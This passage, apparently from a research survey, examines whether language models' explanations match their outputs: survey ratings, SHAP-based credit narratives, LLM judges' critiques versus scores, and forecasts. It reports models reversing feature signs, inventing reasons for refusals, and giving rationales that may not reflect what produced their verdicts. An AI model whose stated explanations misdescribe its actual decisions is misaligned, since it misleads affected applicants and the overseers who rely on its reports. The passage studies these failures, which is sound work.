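Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.57. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.07, which add up to 0.25. The probabilities are then 0%, 8%, 24%, 40% and 28%, and the mean rating is 3.88.

The table compares GPT-4o's answers with those of the real participants, whose mean rating was 4.0. Similarity to the human distribution is 1 minus the largest difference, across all ratings, between the shares of GPT-4o's and participants' answers at or below that rating. The last column shows how well GPT-4o's answers ranked the products, as a percentage of the best correlation that the human data allow.

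| GPT-4o's answer | Mean rating | Similarity to human distribution | Ranking of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct number | 2.96 | 0.26 | 82% |
| Text, rated by GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.72 | 85% |
| Text, rated by semantic similarity | 3.77 | 0.88 | 90% |

When GPT-4o gave a number directly, it nearly always chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Its texts were more favourable than these numbers by both ways of rating them. The occasional direct 2 or 4 was still enough to rank the products fairly well.

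The realistic distribution is less impressive than it looks. Some of its variety comes from the method, because semantic similarity spreads even a clear answer over several ratings. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys. When they left out the personal details, Gemini 2.0 Flash's distributions were very close to the human ones, with a similarity of 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. In a similar test with GPT-4o, the same texts averaged 4.61 when GPT-4o rated them and 3.92 when scored by semantic similarity. That difference is almost as large as the one in the table between GPT-4o's direct numbers and its texts.

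The method is also unreliable for individual texts. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tried a version of it on 69 human-written answers with known ratings. The method gave the exact rating for 65% to 67% of them and came within one point for 91%. It did worst on hedged or understated answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 87% of the same answers correctly and was never more than one point off. In an earlier test of the method, replacing formal reference statements with everyday ones raised the number of correct ratings from 9 to 14 out of 17.

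Claude wrote 345 texts, each to express a particular rating. Claude recovered the intended rating in 73% of cases, GPT-4o in 75% and semantic similarity in 50%. Claude and GPT-4o gave the same rating 86% of the time, so Claude did not seem to read its own writing in a special way. These results give little support to Vera Pichardo's worry that a model rating its own text is like a student grading their own exam, which is her reason for preferring semantic similarity.

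Maier and colleagues prefer the ratings inferred from free text because they look more like people's. That is a good reason for using them to predict a survey, but it doesn't settle which answer better represents the model. The direct 3s may be a safe default, and the favourable texts may come from a tendency to write kindly about products. It seems best to report both, as answers to two different requests. A check of agreement has to use the number the model gave, because a rating inferred from the text will always agree with the text.

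## Feature-importance narratives: sign, rank and value

A bank's prediction program may refuse a loan based on many facts about the applicant, each of which changed the predicted risk by a different amount. Some researchers give these amounts to a language model and ask it to write an explanation for the applicant. This explanation is easier to check than a review or a forecast because each claim in it corresponds to its own number.

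### SHAP values

The amounts often come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Each feature gets a share of the difference between this prediction and the average one. Suppose a program predicts a 30% risk of default for the average applicant and 55% for this one:

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
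| Loan length | 48 months | +0.20 | 1 |
| Yearly income | €24,000 | +0.13 | 2 |
| Current account | None | −0.08 | 3 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.25, the difference between 0.30 and 0.55. Each value's sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, and the rank orders the features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign.

To get the 0.20 for loan length, SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order. While a feature is hidden, values from other applicants take its place. Suppose revealing the loan length adds 0.18 when the income is hidden but 0.22 after the income is revealed, because a long loan is riskier on a low income. The income comes before the loan length in three of the six orders, so the average is 0.20. With many features there are too many orders to try, so programs use shortcuts or a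 sample of the orders.

### From table to prose and back

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced an automatic check for these narratives. One language model receives the table and writes the narrative. A second model, which doesn't see the SHAP values, reads the narrative and lists the sign, rank and value stated for each feature. A short program then compares this list with the table.

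Suppose the narrative for the loan reads, "The main reason is the 60-month loan. The lack of a current account also raised the risk, and a modest income added a little to it." The second model should extract this:

| Feature | Sign | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | Up (correct) | 1 (correct) | 60 months (wrong) |
| Current account | Up (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | None (correct) |
| Yearly income | Up (correct) | 3 (wrong) | Not stated |

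If the narrative mentions *n* features and leaves an item unstated for *u* of them, the accuracy for that item is

correct answers / (*n* − *u*).

Sign accuracy is therefore 2/3, or 67%, and rank accuracy is 1/3, or 33%. Value accuracy is 1/2, or 50%, because the denominator excludes the unstated income value. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) instead counts an unstated value as correct, which gives 67%. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) This resembles the lenient policy for the housing forecasts, because a narrative that stated no values would score 100%.

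Rank accuracy penalizes small mistakes heavily. Swapping two features makes both ranks wrong, so a narrative about three features can only score 0%, 33% or 100%.

These studies use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the table, which the three accuracies measure. The language model is not explaining an answer of its own, so the accuracies show only whether it reproduced the numbers it was given.

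### Signs that models turn round

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues made 60 tables from three prediction tasks: whether a football team would have the man of the match, whether a borrower was a good risk and whether a student would pass. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote narratives about the four most important features. The models got at least 96% of the signs and 82% of the ranks right. The researchers also wrote narratives from the same tables and got about 97% of the signs right.

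Sign accuracy was 96% to 99% when the prompt told models to emphasise each feature's sign and rank, but 77% to 92% with a shorter prompt. Some of the errors were sentences too vague for anyone to work out the sign.

A high sign accuracy doesn't prove that a model used the signs in the table. It could get some right without the table, because past failures can be expected to lower a student's predicted chance of passing. To test this, the researchers reversed every sign in the tables before giving them to the models. Narratives that followed the altered tables would have matched only about 4% of the original signs. The actual narratives matched between 15% (Mistral Large) and 31% (GPT-4o and Llama 3), so the models had changed some signs back. In the student narratives, they did this most often for past failures, where the altered table could imply that failing classes had helped. The models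 still followed the altered table for 69% to 85% of the features, so they also used the table.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found the same behaviour with unaltered tables. Five language models explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. Each table listed the top three features.

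| Language model | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. The two small models did this with 51% to 59% of the helpful features, and Claude with 3%. These figures imply that roughly 40% of the listed features were helpful. Blaming every feature for the refusal would therefore get about 60% of the signs right, only about 11 percentage points below GPT-4o-mini's 71.2%.

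In the promotions data, one to five years of work experience always helped the employee, but GPT-4o-mini got the sign wrong in 37 of 39 cases. A larger share of women than men had that much experience (53% and 26%), so GPT-4o-mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. This gap seems to come from the employees' experience rather than their demographic group. GPT-4o-mini had the same problem with young employees, and relabelling them as older, with everything else unchanged, made almost no difference.

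Models also invented reasons when the table contained none. In a third of the student cases, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the decision was to assign remedial classes, probably because the researchers set the threshold so low that a 10% predicted chance of failing was enough. Two models told students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past".

A rule that compared only the overall direction of the text with the decision would misjudge these cases, recording a mismatch for an accurate narrative that lists three points in the student's favour and a match for one with invented failings. A general word list would also have trouble with the other narratives. When Van den Bulck and colleagues counted positive and negative words using a list developed for product reviews, the average tone was positive for every model on every dataset, although every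 narrative explained a refusal. Some of the positive words, such as "commitment" and "stability", came from the subject matter of the promotions data.

### Errors by the extracting model

In the poker study, a parser's misreadings created most of the apparent contradictions. Extraction errors are unlikely to explain most of the reversed signs here. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct, with one wrong sign among the other six. At three features per narrative, that is about one wrong sign in 300, compared with the 86 in 300 that GPT-4o-mini got wrong.

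The 2024 tests of the extracting model don't show how often it would catch a single reversed sign. In the first test, the model flagged all 60 narratives that the researchers had made from shuffled tables. But shuffling usually creates several errors, and the model needed to detect only one to flag a narrative. In the second, it flagged 8 of the 60 narratives written by people, and 7 of these were wrong or ambiguous. The researchers assumed that the other 52 were correct, so this test couldn't reveal errors that the model had missed.

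Ranks are harder to extract than signs. He and Martens had five language models each extract information from the same 100 narratives several times. In one run with Llama 3.3 70B, rank accuracy was 83.0% and sign accuracy was 92.0%. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.2, they were 92.2% and 95.0%. One narrative discussed its features in the right order but introduced the last one with "most critically". Others described several features with words like "slightly" and "minor", so a reader can't tell which mattered more.

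A majority vote of the five models helped, but not always. In one set of experiments, 18 extraction errors remained after the vote. In 4 of these cases all five models misread the narrative, and in the other 14 at least one model read it correctly but was outvoted.

He and Martens mainly wanted to use the extractions to improve the narratives. Their program flagged the features with errors, and a model used this feedback to rewrite the text. After two rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives with a reported error fell from 30 to 3 out of 100. Claude also did the extraction, so part of this drop may have occurred because the rewrites were easier for Claude to read. Some rewrites added phrases such as "second most impactful", which would also help human readers.

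The results were much worse when another agent also suggested how to improve the prose's flow. Errors remained in 28 narratives, and rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. The agent sometimes recommended grouping similar features or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense, which makes a narrative more plausible but less accurate.

### A model's account of its own predictions

A harder test is to have the language model make the prediction itself and say whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. Researchers then have no supplied table to check against, so they have to measure each feature's effect by changing the input and seeing how the prediction changes, much as inserted-word tests do with text.

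*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this with four small open-weight models. The models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan and that a financial worker's licence would expire. The researchers calculated SHAP values for the models' predictions on 250 cases per task, which took around 440 model requests per loan.

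In a separate prompt, the researchers had each model label a feature's impact as positive, neutral or negative. They compared this label with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, counting a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral. In a second version of the prompt, they also requested a brief explanation. The table gives the number of features, out of 47, for which the label matched the measured direction. The percentages in brackets are averages over the three tasks.

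| Language model | Direction only | Direction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 (50.0%) | 27 (57.2%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 (45.6%) | 21 (47.2%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11 (25.0%) | 14 (29.4%) |
| Mistral-7B | 14 (28.9%) | 16 (37.2%) |

AlMarri and colleagues describe the improvement from asking for explanations as moderate but consistent. It looks smaller in counts of features, since Gemma gained four and Llama gained none. Llama's percentage rose only because the tasks have different numbers of features. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so two of the models did no better than chance when they gave only a direction.

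The low scores may be due as much to the question as to the models. The prompt gave only a feature's name and asked what impact it would have "on the classification task". A model could reasonably answer with general information about companies or loans instead of describing its own predictions.

"Positive" is ambiguous as well. In the bankruptcy task, a positive impact meant a higher probability of bankruptcy. If a model called high profits "positive" because they are good for a company, its answer would count as a mistake. With explanations, the four models together agreed with their measured directions for 52% of features in the loan task, where the positive outcome is also the good one, compared with 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. Other differences between the tasks could explain this gap, and Gemma did almost equally well on loans and bankruptcy. Asking whether a feature "raises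 or lowers the probability of bankruptcy" would have removed the ambiguity.

Reducing each feature to a single direction also loses information. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, plotted SHAP values against feature values for three models on the loan data. In all three models' explanations, a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, and the plots mostly matched this. But in Gemma-2-9B's plot, very high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. A single correlation for the whole feature could hide such a reversal. A feature that strongly raised the prediction at both ends of its range could even have a correlation near zero and count as neutral.

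### Which features mattered most

Readers of an explanation usually care which reasons it mentions, as well as the direction of each one's effect. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini name the features that affect their answers most. In one task, a model chose among 13 financial advisers for an invented client with 18 features. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt containing three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice, from 1 to 5. The model then ranked its three most influential features, choosing from a fixed list of names so that no program had to interpret its wording.

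The researchers measured each feature's influence in two ways, with three trials each. *Necessity* is the share of trials in which changing only that feature changed the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share in which the answer stayed the same when they kept that feature and hid or removed the others. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Result | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
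|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

If three features have different scores, swapping two adjacent features in a perfect ranking gives a correlation of 0.5. An average of 0.35 is therefore a little worse than one such swap in every answer.

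The omission rates for advisers are high, but far lower than random choice would produce. Ignoring ties, three features picked at random from the 18 would be the strongest three only once in 816 attempts on average. The comparison is also strict, since it sets the highest of 15 scores against the lowest of three. Each score comes from only three trials, so one of the 15 may be high by luck. The rates for prompts are lower partly because a prompt with three or four risky passages has few to omit.

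More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose features. In the adviser task, it omitted a more sufficient feature in 76% of answers without reasoning and 40% with the most reasoning. Its ranking of the features it chose did not improve as steadily.

The way a model's behaviour is measured also affects the result. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the passage that two Claude models had named as most important with one from a different risk category, the rating changed in 70.6% of trials. It still changed in 31.1% when the replacement came from the same category. Some of the apparent influence of a risk category may therefore be sensitivity to exact wording. Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also rank features differently. In the adviser task, the two rankings of the named features had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so a model that correctly named the most necessary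 features could score poorly on sufficiency.

### Agreement with the world

A model can describe its own predictions correctly and still be wrong about the world. AlMarri and colleagues' credit-risk study also trained LightGBM, a conventional prediction program, on the loan data. In LightGBM, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment, while in all three language models it lowered it. A language model that said high rates make repayment less likely would have described itself accurately but disagreed with LightGBM. (LightGBM isn't a perfect guide to the world either. It also received each loan's grade, which is closely related to the interest rate, so the effect it assigned to the rate alone may be misleading.)

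Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, compared models' statements directly with real data. For neighbourhoods in four American metropolitan areas, models said whether each feature, such as income or access to public transport, lowered, raised or had no effect on a measure of residents' travel. The researchers coded these answers as −1, +1 and 0, then multiplied each one by the sign of the feature's coefficient in a regression on phone location data. The coefficient estimates the feature's effect with the other features held fixed.

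A product of +1 does not necessarily mean agreement, nor −1 disagreement, because each push depends on the neighbourhood's value for that feature. Suppose people in richer areas travel further, so the coefficient for income is positive. An explanation that low income pushes travel down in a poor area is right, yet the product is −1. Abrar and colleagues therefore looked at how the product changes from neighbourhoods with very low values to those with very high ones.

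| Sign of coefficient | Push in a poor area | Push in a rich area | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1, then +1 | Rising, so the model agrees |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1, then −1 | Falling, so the model disagrees |

The label "no clear trend" was recorded when a statistical test found neither a rise nor a fall. Like a neutral text, this label is ambiguous, since the model may have found no effect or given inconsistent answers.

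Gemma 3 27B gave most features the same direction regardless of the city or the measure of travel. A larger share of Asian residents was associated with less travel in 27 of 28 regression results, but Gemma's answers implied more travel in all 25 cases with a clear trend. Its answers implied less travel for a larger share of Black residents in all 25 clear cases. Some disagreements may arise because the regression holds other features fixed, which can give an effect a different sign from the simple pattern that a model might be drawing on. But that would not explain why Gemma's directions hardly varied between measures as different as the distance people travel and the variety of their routes.

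These results don't show whether Gemma described its predictions correctly. It may have predicted more travel where the share of Asian residents was higher, in which case its statements matched its behaviour and both were wrong. To find out, researchers would have to change that share in the input and see whether the prediction rises or falls.

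## Judges whose critique and score disagree

A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, usually by writing a short critique and giving a score or a verdict. Developers may use the score to rank models or reward them in training, and people read the critique to learn why an answer did well or badly.

Keyword rules are poorly suited to these critiques. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges decide whether an answer meets one criterion at a time, and some criteria describe faults. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the judge writes that the answer is concise, the correct verdict is "false". A keyword rule or a sentiment classifier would record a mismatch between the praise and the negative verdict, although the two agree. To check agreement, researchers have instead tried asking another model, inferring the verdict from the critique, and asking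 people.

### Asking another model

The study uses a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as an auditor. It receives the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decides whether the critique supports the verdict. Its instructions depend on the kind of verdict:

- "True" requires a critique that supports every part of the criterion.
- "False" requires a critique that identifies at least one missing, contradicted or insufficient part.
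- A score from 0 to 10 has to be a reasonable summary of how far, according to the critique, the answer meets the criterion. Small differences are acceptable, and the auditor must not object just because it would have graded the answer differently.

Vague critiques also count as inconsistent. "The answer meets this criterion" doesn't contradict a verdict of "true", but it fails because it gives no reason. This rule is defensible because such a critique is useless to a reader. But the resulting rate combines contradictions with missing reasons, as the strict policy did for the housing forecasts. A separate label for vague critiques would distinguish the two.

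The researchers compared formats in eight settings, combining two judges, two models in training and two subjects (medicine and science). In seven of the eight, true/false verdicts matched their critiques more often than scores did. The auditor's rules may explain part of this, because a 7 can fail if the critique fits a 3 better, while "false" passes if the critique includes one real gap. But the scoring prompt required judges to name what was missing whenever they gave less than 10, which should have helped scores match their critiques.

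Judges that gave the verdict first were also more consistent in seven of the eight settings, in line with the essay-scoring result described earlier.

Judges whose critiques and verdicts agreed more often were not always more useful for training. The researchers used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train small models, then tested those models on new questions. Scores from 0 to 10 produced a better model than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, even though the scores matched their critiques less often. The training method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward, and scores produce fewer ties than true/false verdicts. The method also uses only the number, so a critique that doesn't fit the number doesn't directly harm training.

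Putting the verdict first, however, improved consistency and training. Verdict-first judges gave the best or joint best result in 12 of 16 comparisons with judges that wrote the critique first or wrote none. The advantage was greatest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, perhaps because writing faulty critiques first led it to wrong verdicts. Many of the differences in both experiments were no larger than the variation between repeated training runs, so it is uncertain whether more consistent judges are more useful or less.

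### Inferring the verdict from the critique

An auditor sees the verdict, which could influence how it reads the critique. *Natural-language inference*, the task Şenol and colleagues gave their small model, avoids this problem. The task is to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A program for this task gives a probability for each relation, and the probability that the first text implies the second is the *entailment probability*.

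In *PRIMEAPE*, twelve judges compared pairs of responses on criteria such as relevance and truthfulness, wrote a reason and chose A, B or a tie. The researchers gave each reason to an inference program with three statements: that A is better, that B is better, and that they are equally good. They took the statement with the highest entailment probability as the implied verdict and compared it with the judge's actual choice.

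To test the program, people read 390 of the judges' reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the responses, and chose A, B, a tie or "Can't tell". The program agreed with them on 72%. It agreed on 83.6% when its highest entailment probability was at least 0.5, and on 60.5% otherwise. Scoring only the cases that reach 0.5 would therefore improve accuracy, but it would leave more than half of the answers unscored, because only about 44% of all the judges' reasons reached that threshold.

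The program always picks the most probable statement, even if all three probabilities are close to zero, so it can never answer "Can't tell". The researchers counted each "Can't tell" from people as a mismatch, which accounts for 30 of the 109 mismatches. Without those, the program agreed with people on 281 of 360 reasons, or 78%. In another 40 cases it chose a tie where people saw a preference, and in 30 it chose A where people chose B, or the reverse. It did far worse in Yoruba, where it chose A for all 13 human-written reasons stating that "Response B is the best in every respect". The researchers left Yoruba out of these measures.

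The program's errors also changed the results. The table covers the 390 reasons, and a verdict is wrong if it differs from the choice of a human annotator who compared the responses.

| Result | Inference program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reason implies the judge's verdict, when the verdict is right | 79.1% | 84.7% |
| Reason implies the judge's verdict, when the verdict is wrong | 70.1% | 86.6% |
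| Reason implies the correct verdict, when the judge's is wrong | 14.4% | 2.1% |

People found that the judges justified wrong verdicts about as coherently as right ones, and they flagged reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of cases. The program, by contrast, detected more contradictions when the judges were wrong. If that result held up, inconsistency would be a useful warning sign of a wrong verdict.

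The errors may also distort comparisons between judges. The program matched human judgments on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, although these figures are based on 24 to 39 reasons per judge. In the full results, it rated Gemini as consistent 86.9% of the time and Qwen 73.0%. Some of that gap could be because Gemini's prose is easier for the program to interpret.

Many reasons also state the verdict outright. If a judge writes "Response B is better" and chooses B, the two agree whatever the rest of the text contains. The researchers therefore deleted every sentence with a word such as "better" or "equally" and ran the program again. For wrong verdicts, the remaining text still implied the judge's choice in 59.0% of cases and the human choice in 22.5%, so the judges' arguments usually supported their verdicts too.

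The deletions also caused errors. In one case, Gemini preferred B, and the remaining sentence criticised A's list as imprecise. But the program found almost no support for any of the three statements and chose A.

### Asking people

In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people directly rate how well explanations matched scores. Their system scores image captions from 0 to 1 and explains the scores. To train it, they had GPT-4o write explanations for captions that people had already scored. Four raters then judged 100 of these explanations from 1 (completely misaligned with the score) to 4 (fully aligned), considering only the explanation and the score.

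The researchers chose a four-point scale instead of a five-point one so that raters couldn't give a neutral answer. Raters still had to score vague explanations, and the description of a 2 covers both noticeable mismatches and gaps in logic that make the connection unclear. The scale therefore groups contradiction with vagueness, as the auditing model did. This mattered little here because low ratings were rare. The average was 3.72 with a standard deviation of 0.52, which is possible only if no more than about 4% of the ratings were below 3. The sample contained similar numbers of low, middling and high scores, so explanations that praised every caption would not have been rated this highly.

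GPT-4o never saw the scores, so it couldn't have fitted its explanations to them. People had scored the captions earlier, so the explanations couldn't have influenced the scores either. The explanations and scores agreed because both were responses to the same captions. An explanation and a score can therefore be highly consistent even when they were produced independently.

Kim and colleagues first tried showing GPT-4o the score. It then often criticised low-scoring captions for all three of fluency, relevance and level of detail, even when the captions did well on some of these. A rater who saw only the explanation and the score would probably find them consistent, but the explanation would be less accurate about the caption.

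### Changing the score

*TRACE*, the system with separate scoring and explaining models, deliberately gives the score to its explaining model. When the researchers changed that score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the explanation matched the new score in 89% of cases.

This shows that the explaining model responds to the score, which is useful to know because explanations written without regard to the score would often contradict the number on the screen. But the scoring model took no part in the test, so whatever led it to give the statement 0.3 was unchanged when the explaining model wrote an argument for 0.8. That argument cannot explain how the scoring model reached 0.8, because the scoring model never gave that score. The same explaining model wrote the argument for 0.3, with no more access to the scoring process.

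The scoring model's training makes a gap between score and explanation quite likely. The researchers calculated the correct rating for each training text by multiplying its publisher's reliability rating by an estimate of how much information remained after they deliberately damaged the text. Shuffling words within some passages, for example, multiplied the rating by 0.55. The scoring model may therefore have learned to give low ratings to jumbled sentences or to the style of certain publishers. The explaining model would still write about factual accuracy and evidence, because its instructions list those criteria.

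The researchers acknowledge that the justifications are descriptions written after the fact, and that they had not formally tested whether the justifications were faithful. However, 81% of the 53 users they surveyed reported more confidence when they received both a score and a justification.

The test also penalises behaviour that some users might want. If the explaining model received an absurdly high rating for a false claim and objected to the rating, the researchers would count the objection as a failure to follow the score.

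### From a fault to a number of points

A judge's critique and score can each look reasonable even when the score doesn't follow from the critique. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 answers by high-school students to 14 maths problems. The models analysed each answer against a marking scheme, identified mistakes and then gave a score. Depending on the model, from 26.3% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) to 48.7% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the scores were at least two points away from an expert's. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, none of their scores differed from the expert's by that much.

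In one answer, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, when it equals sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro identified this as a major error but gave the answer 11 out of 14, because many of the later steps would have been valid if the first had been right. The expert gave it 2, since most of the remaining work was about the wrong function.

In another example, a student had to find when a sequence is geometric, meaning each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student checked only the first three terms and later made a mistake in a sum. Gemini identified both faults and deducted one point for the first and three for the second, giving 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

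An auditing model could easily pass both answers, because Gemini's critiques explain why it gave partial credit, and many teachers do give credit for sound work that follows an early slip. Gemini's error is in how many points it deducted for each mistake, which has to be judged against the marking scheme rather than by whether the critique and score agree. A simple keyword rule might flag the words "major error" next to 11 out of 14, but it would also flag a judge that was right to be lenient.

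Checking this step would require the judge to list a deduction for every fault, so that a person or program could compare the list with the marking scheme. The labelled lines in the poker study similarly let a program apply the rule to the agent's own numbers. Such a list could reveal deductions like Gemini's on the sequence problem, where it took off only one point for a missing proof.

Mao and colleagues conclude from these examples that the judges have less trouble finding errors than deciding how heavily to penalise them. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but among 64 of Gemini's scores that were off by at least two points, 26 involved disagreement about how severely to penalise a mistake, 20 involved gaps in logic, and 18 involved missing or unusual steps. Giving the two best judges a pair of marked answers to the same problem didn't help much, as they still matched the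 expert's exact score less than 40% of the time. These judges date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Agreement with human reasons

The checks so far compare a judge's critique with its own score. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead compare the critique with people's reasons for preferring one response to another. They had GPT-5 split each person's written reasons into separate points, usually with specific evidence, and kept cases with three to seven points. The judge listed five reasons of its own, and another model matched them to the human ones. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a single broad remark couldn't earn credit for several. Partial matches could earn partial credit.

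The score for a case is *m*/*h*, where *m* is the total credit from the best set of matches and *h* is the number of human reasons. *Rationale consistency* is the average of this score over all cases. It measures how fully the judge's reasons match the human ones, not whether they agree with the judge's own verdict, so it doesn't measure consistency in the sense used here.

In one case, the task was to write advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. People preferred response B and listed four points, including that A omitted the game's name and exceeded the character limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of the four points and scored 75%. o3-mini found none and scored 0%. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and noted that B described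 its advertisements as under 100 characters.

o3-mini's reasons do support its verdict, so any of the earlier checks would probably pass them. They may even be faithful. If o3-mini really chose B for its emoji and labels, it gave an honest account of a shallow judgement. Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", but a low score doesn't show that the model concealed anything. Nor does o3's high score show that its listed reasons produced its verdict.

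The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, partly because the measure is strict. A judge gets no credit for a good reason that the annotator didn't mention, and its five reasons can't fully match a list of six or seven. The scores barely depended on which of two models did the matching, but both models could make the same mistakes.

*PRIMEAPE* also used the inference program to estimate how much of the human reasoning each judge's reasons covered. Coverage averaged 36% to 39% for right verdicts, depending on the prompt, and 21% to 23% for wrong ones. The people who read the judges' reasons had found them no less consistent for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones therefore looks more useful for finding bad verdicts than checking whether the judge agrees with itself, but people have to write the human reasons first.

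Training can also improve one kind of agreement while weakening another. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for choosing the response that people preferred, the share of human reasons it recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. Rewarding it only for matching human reasons led it to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The share of reasons recovered rose to 37.2% when they rewarded matched reasons only if the verdict was also right.

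## Forecasts and stated confidence

A model's forecast can change in the direction its explanation implies but by the wrong amount, just as a judge can find the right mistake but deduct the wrong number of points. For example, a model might write that demand will be four times its usual level but raise its forecast by only a third. Words such as "likely" are also hard to check because they express a degree of confidence rather than a direction.

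### Right explanation, wrong forecast

In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for this error in forecasts of time series such as road traffic and energy use. Each task has a list of past values and a text that should change the forecast, for example a note that one of the coming days is a public holiday. They prompted the model to go through the text, finish with a sentence on how the text affects the forecast, and then give the forecast.

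The researchers described the correct effect for each of 20 tasks and had five people check the descriptions; at least four of them accepted each description. Three language models then judged whether each explanation contained the key points of the researchers' description. On 60 explanations that people also judged, the models' majority verdict matched the people's 98% of the time.

To judge the forecasts, the researchers ran each model with and without the text and compared the errors in the part of the series that the text should affect. A forecast counted as improved if the text cut the error by at least 50%.

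Models with 3 billion parameters explained the effect wrongly in most tasks, while those with 14 billion or more usually got it right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with a correct explanation and an improved forecast in 75% of tasks. There were 20 tasks, so each one accounts for 5 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

Ashok and colleagues call it an "Execution Gap" when the explanation was right but the forecast didn't improve enough. They report this gap in 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the model and the threshold for improvement. The gap was between 0% and 15% when they required a 30% cut in error, and between 20% and 55% when they required an 80% cut. They conclude that the gap persists at every threshold, though the 0% suggests that at least one model had no gap at the 30% threshold.

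Gemini 2.5 Pro's result also raises doubts about the measure. It had fewer full successes than the much smaller Qwen 2.5-14B, yet its forecasts had the lowest error of the models tested across all 71 benchmark tasks (0.108, compared with 0.247 for Qwen and 0.271 for GPT-5.2). The researchers measured improvement against each model's own forecast without the text, so a model that starts with a good forecast has less room to improve. This may explain some of Gemini's shortfall in full successes.

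Suppose electricity use is normally 100 units, and the text says that a heatwave will make it four times as high. Without the text, the model forecasts 100. With it, the model correctly writes "four times the usual level" and gives one of these forecasts:

| Forecast | Direction | Cut in error | Multiple of usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Up | 10% | 1.3 |
| 250 | Up | 50% | 2.5 |
| 400 | Up | 100% | 4 |

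A directional rule accepts all three. The 50% threshold rejects the first but accepts the second, although 250 isn't four times 100. A better measure of consistency would compare the multiple in the explanation with the multiple in the forecast. This would also keep consistency separate from accuracy, since a model can be wrong about the heatwave and still give an explanation that matches its forecast.

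Many of the faulty explanations would also have passed a directional rule. In 34% of them, the main problem was a missing quantity, such as "significantly higher" instead of "4 times". In another 28%, the model failed to explain that the zeros recorded during past maintenance periods should be ignored when working out the trend. A keyword rule for direction would miss this omission because the correct explanation doesn't involve a direction.

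No forecast improved when the explanation was incorrect, so a correct explanation was a useful sign of a better forecast. But writing the explanation doesn't seem to have helped, because every model's average error stayed about the same when the researchers didn't ask for one. The models may have worked out the effect whether or not they were asked to explain it, or they may have failed to apply it in both cases, much as some poker agents restated a rule and then overrode it.

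### Estimates inside the reasoning

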